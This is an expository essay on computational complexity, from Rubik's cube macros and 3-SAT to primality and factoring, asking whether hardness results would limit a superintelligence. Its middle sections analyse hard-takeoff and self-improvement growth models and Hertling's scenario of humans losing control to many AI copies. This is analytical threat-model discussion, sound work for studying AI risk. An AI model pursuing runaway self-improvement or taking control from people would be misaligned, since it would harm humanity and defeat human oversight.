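# Exhaustive search, constructive methods, and whether computational complexity limits a superintelligence

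## Searching through possibilities and constructing an answer

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much work a problem takes and how that work grows as the problem gets larger. For many problems the obvious method is exhaustive search, which means trying candidate solutions one after another until one works or all have failed. The number of candidates often grows so fast that no computer could check them all, even for problems of modest size. Occasionally someone finds a constructive method, which builds the answer step by step from the problem's structure without running through the candidates. A superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, might find constructive methods where people know only search, but it might also meet problems that have no such method.

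Rubik's cube illustrates the difference. Its 8 corner pieces can occupy their places in 8! orders with 3 orientations each, and its 12 edge pieces in 12! orders with 2 orientations each. Turning the faces reaches only one in twelve of these combinations, as MIT's *The Mathematics of the Rubik's Cube* (2009) explains, which leaves 8! · 3⁸ · 12! · 2¹² / 12, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. A computer would need nearly 1,400 years to check them all at a billion per second. Yet many people solve the cube in minutes. According to Simon Fraser University's *A Basic 5-Step Solution of Rubik's Cube*, four types of move sequence are enough: one cycles three corners, one twists two corners, one cycles three edges and one flips two edges.

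### How a sequence moves only three pieces

The corner cycle shows why such sequences exist at all. L, U and D stand for a clockwise quarter turn of the left, upper and lower face, and a raised −1 marks the same turn backwards. The sequence has eight turns:

L D⁻¹ L⁻¹ · U · L D L⁻¹ · U⁻¹

The first three turns replace the corner at the top front left with a corner from the bottom layer. They disorder the lower two layers but change nothing else in the top one. U then rotates the top layer, bringing a different corner to the top front left. The next three turns are the first three in reverse. They restore the lower layers except for one corner, because they carry down the corner now at the top front left and bring the first corner back up. The last turn rotates the top layer back. Seventeen of the twenty movable pieces are where they began, and the other three, all corners, have changed places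 in a cycle.

MIT's notes give the general rule behind this without proof. If two sequences move only one piece in common, then doing the first, doing the second, undoing the first and undoing the second moves exactly three pieces. To cycle three corners that lie elsewhere, the solver turns them into position, runs the sequence, and reverses the preparatory turns. *Commutators*, an online guide for cube enthusiasts, works through an example in which the whole process takes nine turns.

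*God's Number is 20* (Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues, 2010) reports that the methods a person can memorise for solving a Rubik's Cube typically need more than forty moves, and shows by computation that twenty are always enough. Any turn of a face counts as one move, including a half turn. The computation took about 35 years of processor time. A good desktop computer could find solutions of twenty moves or fewer for 3,900 random positions a second, but it could find provably shortest solutions for only 0.36 a second, which is roughly ten thousand times slower.

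Complexity theory barely applies to the ordinary cube, because it is one finite puzzle and an enormous table could in principle hold every answer. The theory needs a family of puzzles that grows, and the natural family is the n×n×n cube. *Algorithms for Solving Rubik's Cubes* (Demaine, Demaine and colleagues, 2011) extends the constructive folk methods to any n, using a constant number of moves per piece and so on the order of n² moves in all. It then saves a further factor of log n by making single turns help many pieces at once. But *Solving the Rubik's Cube Optimally is NP-complete* (Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy, 2017) proves that a fast method for finding the shortest solution would yield fast methods for a huge class of other problems that have no known fast method. The proof covers moves that turn a single slice. It leaves open the case in which one move may turn several adjacent layers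 together, which is closer to how people handle a large cube.

### How a machine might find the sequences itself

Since the method depends almost entirely on the memorised sequences, it matters where they come from. In *Say Not “Complexity”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls telling Marcello, a young olympiad competitor in mathematics and computing, that programming a computer with a known method is trivial. He then asked how an AI would invent for itself the idea of a “macro”, a sequence of moves used as a single step. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need “complexity” to do this and “complexity” to do that, and Yudkowsky stopped him. The word, in its everyday sense of intricacy, which has nothing to do with running times, is compatible with any mechanism, so it explains none. Yudkowsky came to prefer saying “magic” in such places, because that at least makes it clear that an explanation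 is missing.

Korf (1982) filled part of the gap for the cube in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*. The paper noted that every known strategy must temporarily break up finished parts of the cube to make progress, so a program that never undoes a completed subgoal will fail. Korf's program instead used a table with a column for each piece, in a fixed order, and a row for each position and orientation the piece might have. Each entry is a macro, a stored sequence of moves that brings the piece home and leaves all the earlier pieces back in place at the end. The full table has only 238 entries. These are enough for the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions because, as *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions* observes, where a turn sends a piece depends only on where that piece was, not on the other pieces.

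To fill the table, the program started from the solved cube and tried move sequences in order of length. If two sequences send the first few pieces to the same places, then the first sequence followed by the reverse of the second returns those pieces to where they started. By looking for such matches, the program could find a macro by searching to only half its length. It found all macros of up to eleven turns before memory ran out, and made the remaining ones, some sixteen turns long, by joining shorter macros. This took about 15 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the period. After that, the program solved any cube without search, in 90 turns on average.

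This answers Yudkowsky only in part, since Korf supplied the table and the idea of a macro, and the program supplied the instances. Later work gives the program less. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (Allen, Katz and colleagues, 2020) describes a program given only a simulator and a preference for sequences that change as few variables as possible. A single turn of the cube changes 20 of the 48 movable stickers, so the number of wrong stickers is a poor guide to the distance from the solution. The paper measures this effect on a toy combination lock with ten two-digit dials. When each action moved one dial, the correlation between the number of wrong dials and the true distance to the goal was 1.0. It fell to 0.2 when each action moved two dials on average, and to 0.06 with four.

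People can find macros with even less information. Scientific American recommends picking a short random sequence and repeating it until few pieces are out of place. This works because a sequence usually moves several groups of pieces in cycles of different lengths. The four turns R U R⁻¹ U⁻¹, where R is the right face, cycle three edges and swap two pairs of corners. After three repetitions, the edges are back in place and only the corners are still swapped.

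DeepCube, a neural network system that learned to solve the Rubik's Cube without human solutions, is probably the closest example to the case Yudkowsky described. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) reports that in its solutions to 640 scrambled cubes, the fourteen most frequent three-move sequences all had the form a b a⁻¹, the same pattern of making a move and later undoing it as in the preparatory turns above. Whether this means DeepCube had the concept of a macro is debatable, since the researchers noticed the pattern. In *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, Takano (2021) got near-shortest solutions with an even simpler method, training a network on random scrambles to predict the last move made. Such a network is a heuristic, a method that often works well but isn't guaranteed to work for every input. Macros are also used well beyond puzzles.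 *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) describes a robot planner that extracts macros from demonstrations. In a block-stacking task, it kept just two, picking up a block to put it on the table and picking one up to stack it.

Discovering a constructive method can itself be a search. Korf's program searched through short sequences, which are far fewer than positions, and a good criterion for which sequences to keep made the search feasible.

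### How running time grows

Complexity theorists write the running time of an algorithm as a function of n, the size of the input. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time grows like cⁿ for some c above 1. Subexponential time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. Polynomials also meet this definition, but people usually use "subexponential" for functions between polynomial and exponential, such as 2 to the power √n.

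| n | n² | n³ | 2^√n | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 134 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.0 × 10³⁰¹⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, the 2ⁿ method takes 13 days for n = 50 and 40 trillion years for n = 100. The n³ method handles n = 10,000 in 17 minutes. The values in the 2^√n column stay below those for n³ until n is almost 1,000, then rise far above them. An algorithm's category determines how it compares with others on sufficiently large inputs, but the order can be reversed for inputs of practical size.

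Suppose the computer becomes a million times faster. A million is about 2²⁰, so a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle n + 20 variables in the time it used to need for n. This would raise a limit of 50 variables to 70. A method that takes n³ steps can handle inputs a hundred times larger. The gain for a method that takes 2^√n steps lies in between, with the limit rising, for example, from n = 2,500 to about 4,900.

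A better algorithm can help much more than faster hardware. A method that takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ doubles the largest solvable problem size from 50 to 100. Getting the same gain from hardware would require a machine about 10¹⁵ times faster. Korf's trick of searching only half as deep is an improvement of this kind, though the number of steps still grows exponentially.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

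The main complexity classes contain yes-or-no problems. P contains those that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those whose yes answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given a suitable proof. For example, “Can this n×n×n cube be solved in at most k moves?” is in NP, and the proof is the list of moves. The list has to be short enough to check in polynomial time, and it always can be, because every position has a solution whose length is polynomial in n.

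The definition does not guarantee a short proof when the answer is no. Anyone can check a twenty-move solution of the "superflip", the Rubik's Cube position in which every piece is in its place but every edge is flipped. But no one proved that nineteen moves are not enough until 1995, about fifteen years after the cube appeared. In mathematics generally, finding a proof is harder than checking one, and software can do the checking. The proof assistant Lean, for example, is a program that checks each logical step of a formally written proof.

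The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false, where each condition involves at most three variables, and the question is whether some choice of values satisfies them all. With the variables x, y and z, take four conditions:

1. x or y or z
2. not x, or y
3. not y, or z
4. not x, or not z

One could try all eight possible assignments, but reasoning is quicker. If x is true, then condition 2 makes y true, condition 3 makes z true, and condition 4 fails, which rules out all four assignments where x is true. If x is false, setting y false and z true satisfies all four conditions, so the answer is yes. Adding a fifth condition, “x, or not z”, changes the answer to no. x still has to be false, so z must be false, then y must be false by condition 3, and condition 1 fails. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, and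 shortcuts like these may not rule out enough of them to keep the search manageable as n grows.

Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from A to B converts every input of A, in polynomial time, into an input of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B gives one for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete.

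The proof for the cube is a chain of such translations. Demaine, Eisenstat and Rudoy began with a problem that earlier work had shown to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether a given set of points on a square grid has a round tour that steps from neighbour to neighbour and visits each point exactly once. The leftmost point in the top row can have neighbours only to its right and below, so every tour must use the link between it and the point on its right. They attached a dead-end tail to each of these two points. A path through all the points of the enlarged grid must start at one dead end and finish at the other, and removing the tails and joining the two points turns it into a tour of the original grid. Conversely, removing that link from any tour and adding the tails produces such a path.

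Next they labelled the points with strings of zeros and ones, so that neighbours differ in exactly one digit. From s such strings they built a scrambled cube that can be solved in 2s − 1 moves if and only if the strings can be ordered so that each differs from the next in one digit. The solution uses one move for each string and one for each gap between consecutive strings. Because this translates a problem already known to be hard into the cube problem, it shows that the cube problem is at least as hard. A translation in the other direction would show only that the cube problem is no harder than the tour problem.

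### What a hardness result covers

A program's running time is a fact about that program, and another program may solve the same problem much faster. An earlier algorithm by Furst, Hopcroft and Luks built tables of macros, as Korf's did, but in time proportional to the sixth power of the number of stickers. For Rubik's Cube that is 48⁶, or about 12 billion, which Korf called impractical on the machines of 1982. His own program needed a quarter of an hour. The slower algorithm was the one with the polynomial guarantee, which is another reason not to equate "polynomial" with "fast". An NP-hardness proof, by contrast, applies to every algorithm for the problem, including those no one has thought of yet. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, none of them runs in polynomial time on all inputs.

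NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. The reduction produces very peculiar scrambles, and the proof doesn't show how hard a random one is. That is the average-case question, where inputs come from a stated distribution, for example all positions with equal probability. The average case can be much easier than the worst case. Solution lengths on the ordinary cube hint at this difference. Rokicki and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of all positions need eighteen moves, while fewer than one in a billion need twenty.

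It also matters whether the task demands an exact answer. A short counting argument in the 2011 paper by Demaine and colleagues shows that, on almost every scramble of a large n × n × n cube, the fast constructive method is within a constant factor of the shortest solution. There are on the order of n different moves, so m moves can lead to at most about nᵐ positions. The number of positions grows like 2 to the power of a constant times n², so most positions need at least on the order of n²/log n moves. The constructive method never takes more than a constant multiple of that. It could still be far from optimal on exceptional scrambles, such as a cube three moves from solved. The NP-hard task is to find the shortest solution for every scramble.

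Search and construction are the ends of a range, and most good methods fall between them. In pruned search, a program drops whole branches of possibilities that it can show to be useless, as in the 3-SAT example when x was true. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, used pruned search to find the shortest solutions of randomly scrambled cubes, which no one had done before. He stored the exact number of moves needed to solve certain subsets of the pieces. Since the whole cube needs at least as many moves as any subset, the program could abandon a sequence of moves as soon as the stored number exceeded the moves it had left.

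Dynamic programming is closer to construction. It solves each overlapping subproblem once, stores the answer and assembles the full solution from the stored parts. For cubes with a single long side, such as a 2×2×20 puzzle, the 2011 paper gives a dynamic program that finds the shortest solution in polynomial time, because an optimal solution splits into moves along the long side and moves along the short ones. Korf's 1982 program combines search and construction, searching once for 15 minutes and then solving cubes without further search. The solvers that handle many large NP-complete problems in practice also fall between exhaustive search and construction, and they rely heavily on pruning.

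## The argument that complexity limits a superintelligence

Since an NP-hardness proof covers even the algorithms that a superintelligence might invent, several writers have concluded that such a system would be much less powerful than people hope or fear. The fullest statement of the argument comes from an opponent, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, who reconstructed it in order to attack it. Slightly condensed, it has six premises:

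1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or harder.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger case brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too.

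If these premises hold, the arrival of superhuman AI would change little. Gwern accepts that inference but thinks every premise is doubtful or false. (Gwern's wording of the first premise also mentions tasks "in NP", but NP includes all the easy problems in P, so "NP-hard" is the fairer reading.) Arithmetic gives premise 3 some support, since faster hardware only slightly increases the size of problem a 2ⁿ method can handle.

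### What the argument's defenders wrote

The people who have defended the idea mostly make a narrower claim. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that each gain in intelligence may make the next one harder to achieve, and that real novelty depends largely on luck. The post doesn't use complexity theory, but a reader did in the comments. Designing circuits involves versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities), and managing memory involves graph colouring (colouring linked points so that no two neighbours match). Both are NP-hard, so an AI redesigning its own hardware and software might soon meet diminishing returns. The same reader pointed out that the cases that arise in practice may be easier than the worst ones, and that nearly all the relevant limits are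 conjectures.

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues against a "hard takeoff" in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first posted in 2014. In a hard takeoff, each AI designs a better one, faster and faster, until humans are far behind within days or less. Naam thinks this almost certainly won't happen, because the computation needed to solve interesting problems grows much faster than the size of the problems. His main examples come from chemistry.

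In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) gives six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, the last of which is about computational complexity. Even computers that improve exponentially can't keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. And no computer can solve an undecidable problem, one for which no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. Walsh, a computer scientist, still expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

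In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), Keith Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR in 2013, argues that "hardness" has a definition precise enough to prove theorems about, whereas "intelligence" does not. Hardness results hold for any solver. He infers that hard problems would limit a superintelligence just as they limit people, and that engineers could use them as barriers, as cryptographers already do. He concedes that no one has proved that P differs from NP. Nathan Myhrvold has made the related claim that mathematics will always contain problems too hard for computers.

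### Three claims that need different premises

These writers are defending up to three different conclusions, and it's easy to take support for one as support for another.

The most modest claim is that some problems are out of reach for every machine. For undecidable problems, this is a theorem. For NP-hard problems, it requires assuming P ≠ NP, and in practice something stronger, because P ≠ NP doesn't show that any particular input is out of reach. Adams's argument gives good reason to believe this claim, but the claim involves no comparison between machines and people.

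Anyone who claims that a superintelligence would gain little over humans has to show that people are already close to the limit on the tasks that matter, and that closing the remaining gap would be worth little. If people could solve cases of size 50 and the limit for any physical machine were 400, a superintelligence would still have a lot of room to improve on humans.

The claim that self-improvement must stall assumes that the difficulty of designing a better mind rises faster than the ability of the mind designing it. Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, describes the opposing assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. Anyone who predicts a stall has to deny this thesis, at least beyond some level of intelligence. P ≠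 NP isn't enough to refute it, because no one has shown that designing a mind of intelligence I is an NP-hard problem of size I. The nearest result is a theorem by van Rooij and colleagues about learning human-like intelligence from data. Even if self-improvement does stall, it could stop far above the human level.

### Naam's growth model

Naam quantifies the predicted stall. Suppose the team that built the first AI has intelligence 1, and designing a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of ability. An AI of intelligence 2 has 2 units, enough to design a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. That successor is only 70% as intelligent as its designer, the figure given in Naam's original essay, which Gwern quotes. The next successor would have intelligence 1.19, and later ones would approach 1.

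Gwern objects that the AI could make a successor of level 2 with almost no effort by copying itself. The formula also implies that a team of level 1 can build only a mind of level 1, so the AI of level 2 that the argument starts with should never have existed.

Naam's updated text drops the 70%. The AI now builds a successor that is 40% more intelligent, that successor builds one that is 19% more intelligent, and the gains shrink until intelligence has doubled overall. Naam doesn't give a formula, but the figures fit, to within rounding, a rule that an AI of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence 2√I. The same rule lets a team of intelligence 1 build an AI of intelligence 2.

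| Generation | Original version, √I | Updated version, 2√I |
|---|---|---|
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| 1st successor | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2nd successor | 1.19 | 3.36 |
| 3rd successor | 1.09 | 3.67 |
| Limit | 1 | 4 |

In the updated version self-improvement does stall, at level 4, because 2√4 is 4. If difficulty grows as I to the power p instead of I², the ceiling is 2 to the power p/(p − 1), which is 2.8 for p = 3, 8 for p = 1.5 and 2,048 for p = 1.1. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty is linear or very close to it. The ceiling of 2,048 at p = 1.1 suggests that this conclusion depends heavily on what counts as very close.

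Copying also matters in the updated version, although a copy is no more intelligent than the original. If the work divides well, N copies can do N times as much, so the successor has level 2√(N·I) and the ceiling rises from 4 to 4N. A single AI that works N times as long gets the same result. The ceiling therefore comes from giving every generation the same amount of time and hardware, which is the assumption Gwern objects to.

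In the model, each designer also starts from nothing. Suppose instead that research accumulates, that reaching intelligence I takes I² units of research in total, and that an AI of intelligence I adds I units a year. Getting from I to I + d, for small d, takes about 2·I·d more units, which the AI supplies in about 2d years whatever its level. Intelligence then rises by half a unit a year without limit, but there is no takeoff, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. With linear difficulty, the same calculation gives exponential growth, and with cubic difficulty it gives growth like the square root of time.

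One of Naam's own examples fits this second model better than the first. Intel, he notes, uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, and this feedback loop has not produced a takeoff. But he adds that the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. Steady doubling is exponential growth, so the example counts against a sudden acceleration and equally against levelling off at twice the starting point. (Intel could also add staff and money over the years, which neither model allows for.)

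Walsh gives a simpler example of a ceiling. If each generation gains half as much as the previous one, intelligence never gets beyond double its starting value. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. This is correct, but it gives little support for a fast takeoff, because the first million terms add up to only about 14.

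*the ai explosion might never happen*, another LessWrong post, describes a model in which, with fixed hardware, software doubles faster and faster if the returns to research are above a threshold, and slower and slower if they are below it. Even above the threshold, the returns would eventually worsen. We can't tell from complexity theory which side of the threshold AI research is on. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers who predict an intelligence explosion have given too little support for their assumptions about growth. That seems a reasonable complaint, but it also applies to Naam's square law, which he offers only "by analogy" with the fastest approximate methods in chemistry.

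William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff won't happen, partly because testing takes so long. An AI that occupies 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas one after another, at 12 hours each, needs 1.4 years for one round of improvements. But if hardware gets a hundred times better every decade, the same AI will need 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be many copies, or one copy running up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling thinks humans could lose control of the future this way even if no single mind improved. If so, premise 6 is false, since many AIs of modest ability could together have very large effects.

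### Ways round a hardness result

Premise 1 treats the tasks that matter as though they were the problems in the theorems, which demand an exact answer on every input. Gwern lists seven ways to escape this, roughly in order of increasing practical importance:

1. The result may depend on a conjecture that turns out to be false, or on a type of computer that the agent doesn't have to use.
2. Randomised algorithms can be faster if the user accepts a small chance of error. When each run misses the answer at most half the time and one success is enough, a hundred independent runs all miss it with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰.
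3. Typical inputs may be much easier than the worst ones. The sorting method quicksort takes on the order of n² steps on the worst lists, but it usually beats merge sort, which never takes more than about n log n.
4. A specialised algorithm can use facts that a general one ignores. Any method that sorts by comparing items needs on the order of n log n comparisons. To sort whole numbers from a small range, though, a program can just count how often each one occurs, which takes about n steps.
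5. An approximate answer may be nearly as valuable as the best one.
6. The agent can change the task. A warehouse robot that navigates badly may do well once someone has put barcodes on the floor.
7. The agent can take on tasks that people never attempt, such as working out where in the world a photograph was taken from the image alone.

Randomness probably doesn't make any problem outside P solvable in polynomial time, since most theorists conjecture that an ordinary algorithm can do whatever a randomised one can with at most a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers don't obviously help enough either. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for exhaustive search, takes about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ, which is much faster but still exponential. The case against premise 1 rests mainly on typical inputs, special structure and approximation. Changing the task or choosing another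 one can be just as useful, though it leaves the original problem as hard as before.

Walsh anticipated part of this reply. He grants that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI relies heavily on heuristics, but says there are fundamental limits to how good heuristics can be. 3-SAT is an example. If every condition involves three different variables, only one of the eight ways of setting those variables breaks it, so a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share higher than seven eighths by any fixed margin, even on inputs where some assignment satisfies every condition. However, Håstad's theorem is about worst-case guarantees, and a heuristic might still do far better on the inputs that people care about.

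Yampolskiy gives two replies to Walsh on complexity. He first argues that a system doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a superintelligence would gain little, though the unsolvable problems remain unsolvable. He also argues that other kinds of computing, such as quantum computing and "hypercomputation" (hypothetical machines that could compute what no ordinary computer can), would avoid most of the limits. This argument seems much weaker, because quantum computers have only a small known advantage on NP-complete problems and no one knows how to build a hypercomputer.

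Yampolskiy was gloomier in an earlier paper that he quotes. He wrote that if P ≠ NP, some problems will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware instead of more intelligence. The claim about hardware doesn't follow, because P ≠ NP still allows large savings from better algorithms, such as going from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2) steps.

### Better heuristics and small advantages

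Even if premise 1 were true, people would face the same hard problems. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as electronic computers, so we can't infer from it any difference between them. To defeat humanity, machines would need only heuristics that are less imperfect than the ones evolution gave us, not a way to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Aaronson adds that P = NP wouldn't guarantee a robot uprising.

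In a contest, the heuristics may need to be only slightly better. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Gwern considers a larger gap, between the best human chess rating, about 2882, and the 3358 rating of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula predicts that the program would score 94% in single games and, ignoring draws, win 99.8% of five-game matches.

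In Gwern's business example, a small advantage matters even without repeated games. Shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. If a company makes a profit of 3 on revenue of 100, better planning that cuts its costs by 1.5% raises that profit by almost half. The company can also undercut its competitors, and if it grows a little faster than they do every year, it may end up with most of the market. Premise 5 is flawed because it leaves out this compounding.

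Gwern also compares animal brains. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. By most standards a cat isn't ten times as clever as a mouse, so extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. Yet humans, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade much of the planet. Neuron counts are a crude measure of intelligence, since Gwern lists elephants at 267 billion, about three times the human count. Still, the example makes it hard to infer small consequences directly from diminishing returns.

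Premise 4 is more plausible where there is no opponent. Reginald Raye's essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, which attributes part of its argument to the AI model Claude Opus 5, gives the example of weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the precision of measurement needed for a reliable forecast grows exponentially with the forecast's length. If errors double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence couldn't overcome this limit by thinking harder, although it might build better instruments or find that it didn't need the forecast. Raye accepts that better use of the computers already on Earth could produce enormous amounts of new knowledge.

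### The limit that remains

None of these replies removes the physical limits on computation. Raye lists several, including Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The world generates roughly 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year. A computer that worked at this minimum and erased one bit per candidate could use all of that electricity to check about 3 × 10⁴⁰ candidates, enough to try every assignment of 134 true-or-false variables. A machine that avoided erasing information could in principle check more.

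The Margolus–Levitin bound is harder to avoid, because it limits how many distinct states a physical system with a given energy can pass through per second. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the maximum is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ states per second. The physicist Seth Lloyd used this bound in 2002 to estimate that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. A rough check with 10⁵³ kilograms of matter and 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds gives about 2 × 10¹²¹.

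There are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ ways to set 400 true-or-false variables. A computer made of the whole universe, running for the universe's whole history, could not have tried them all. A tenfold error in Lloyd's estimate of how many operations that computer could have performed would change the number of variables it could search exhaustively by only three or four. Grover's algorithm would raise that number to about 800.

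This limit applies to exhaustive search, and a better algorithm can get past it. A method that takes 2^(n/10) steps would reach Lloyd's figure of 10¹²⁰ at about 4,000 variables. A limit on every possible method would require a lower bound on the problem itself, and no one has proved a strong one for 3-SAT. The usual conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time in the worst case. If ETH is true, the hardest inputs need on the order of cⁿ steps for some c above 1, but the hypothesis doesn't fix c, so the limit could lie at thousands of variables or at millions. P ≠ NP alone would also allow subexponential methods, such as one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but doesn't reach 10¹²⁰ until n is about a million.

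## Testing primes and factoring numbers

Nobody has proved a strong lower bound for factoring whole numbers into primes either, although much of the world's encryption relies on factoring being hard. Testing whether a number is prime turned out to be easy. Trial division can do both by dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to √N. This exhaustive search takes exponential time in n, the number of bits needed to write N, because √N is about 2^(n/2). A 300-digit number can take about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe. An ordinary computer can now tell within a second whether such a number is prime. But if the number is the product of two random 150-digit primes, finding them would break the public factoring record.

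### Proving a number composite without factoring it

The fast tests go back to a theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640. If p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. If we multiply each of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 by a and keep only the remainders, none is 0 and no two are equal, because p is prime. The remainders are therefore the original numbers in some order and have the same product. This means that multiplying the original product by a^(p−1) does not change its remainder. Since p does not divide that product, we can cancel it, so a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1.

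A number that breaks this rule can't be prime. To test 91 with a = 2, a program computes 2⁹⁰ by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder after division by 91 at each step. The powers 2², 2⁴, 2⁸, 2¹⁶, 2³² and 2⁶⁴ leave remainders of 4, 16, 74, 16, 74 and 16. Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, 2⁹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 16 · 16 · 74 · 4, which is 64. A prime would have left 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation shows this without using the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. For a 300-digit number, the same method takes about a thousand squarings and at most as many other multiplications.

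Fermat's test can miss a composite number. With a = 3 it misses 91, because 3⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. A few composite numbers, of which 561 is the smallest, pass for every a that shares no factor with them.

Gary Miller and Michael Rabin closed this gap between 1976 and 1980 with a second property of primes. If p is prime and x² leaves remainder 1, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). It must divide one of the two factors, so x leaves remainder 1 or p − 1. For 91 and a = 3, halving the exponent gives 3⁴⁵, which leaves 27. Its square leaves 1, but 27 is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. For any composite number, at most a quarter of the possible values of a fail to show that it is composite. The probability that fifty random values all fail is therefore at most about 1 in 10³⁰.

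In this case the test also happens to reveal the factors. Since 91 divides 26 · 28 but neither 26 nor 28, it must share a factor with each, and these factors are 13 and 7. This almost never happens with a large product of two random primes, because nearly every a already breaks Fermat's rule, and that failure gives no hint of the factors.

The Miller–Rabin test has a tiny chance of error. Miller's original version has none if an unproved generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, found a polynomial-time test that uses no randomness and doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. It uses the fact that N is prime exactly when N divides every coefficient of (X + 1)^N except the first and last. For N = 5 the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1. For N = 4 they are 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and 4 doesn't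 divide 6. Checking all the coefficients would take longer than trial division. The test therefore folds the polynomial so that only a small number of coefficients remain, and the three researchers proved that checking a modest number of folded polynomials is enough. Their first version took about n¹² steps, and a later variant takes about n⁶. In practice people still use Miller–Rabin, which takes about n³ steps for each value of a.

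### Why factoring is still hard

A primality test can show that a number is not prime by finding one rule that all primes obey and the number breaks, but a factoring method has to produce the factors. To factor a number N, the best known methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. For 91, the numbers 10 and 3 work, since 100 and 9 both leave 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3), which is 7 · 13. When N is large, such pairs are too rare to find by chance. The number field sieve, developed around 1990, assembles a pair from a huge collection of smaller numbers that have only small prime factors. Gathering the collection requires a search, but a far smaller one than trial division.

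The standard estimate of its running time is e to the power 1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3). The exponent grows a little faster than the cube root of n, so the running time is subexponential but still grows faster than any polynomial. The table gives the number of steps to the nearest power of ten, ignoring constant factors.

| Digits in N | Trial division | Number field sieve | Primality, n⁶ variant | Primality, one Miller–Rabin round |
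|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁸ |
| 300 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁸ | 10⁹ |
| 600 | 10³⁰⁰ | 10³⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

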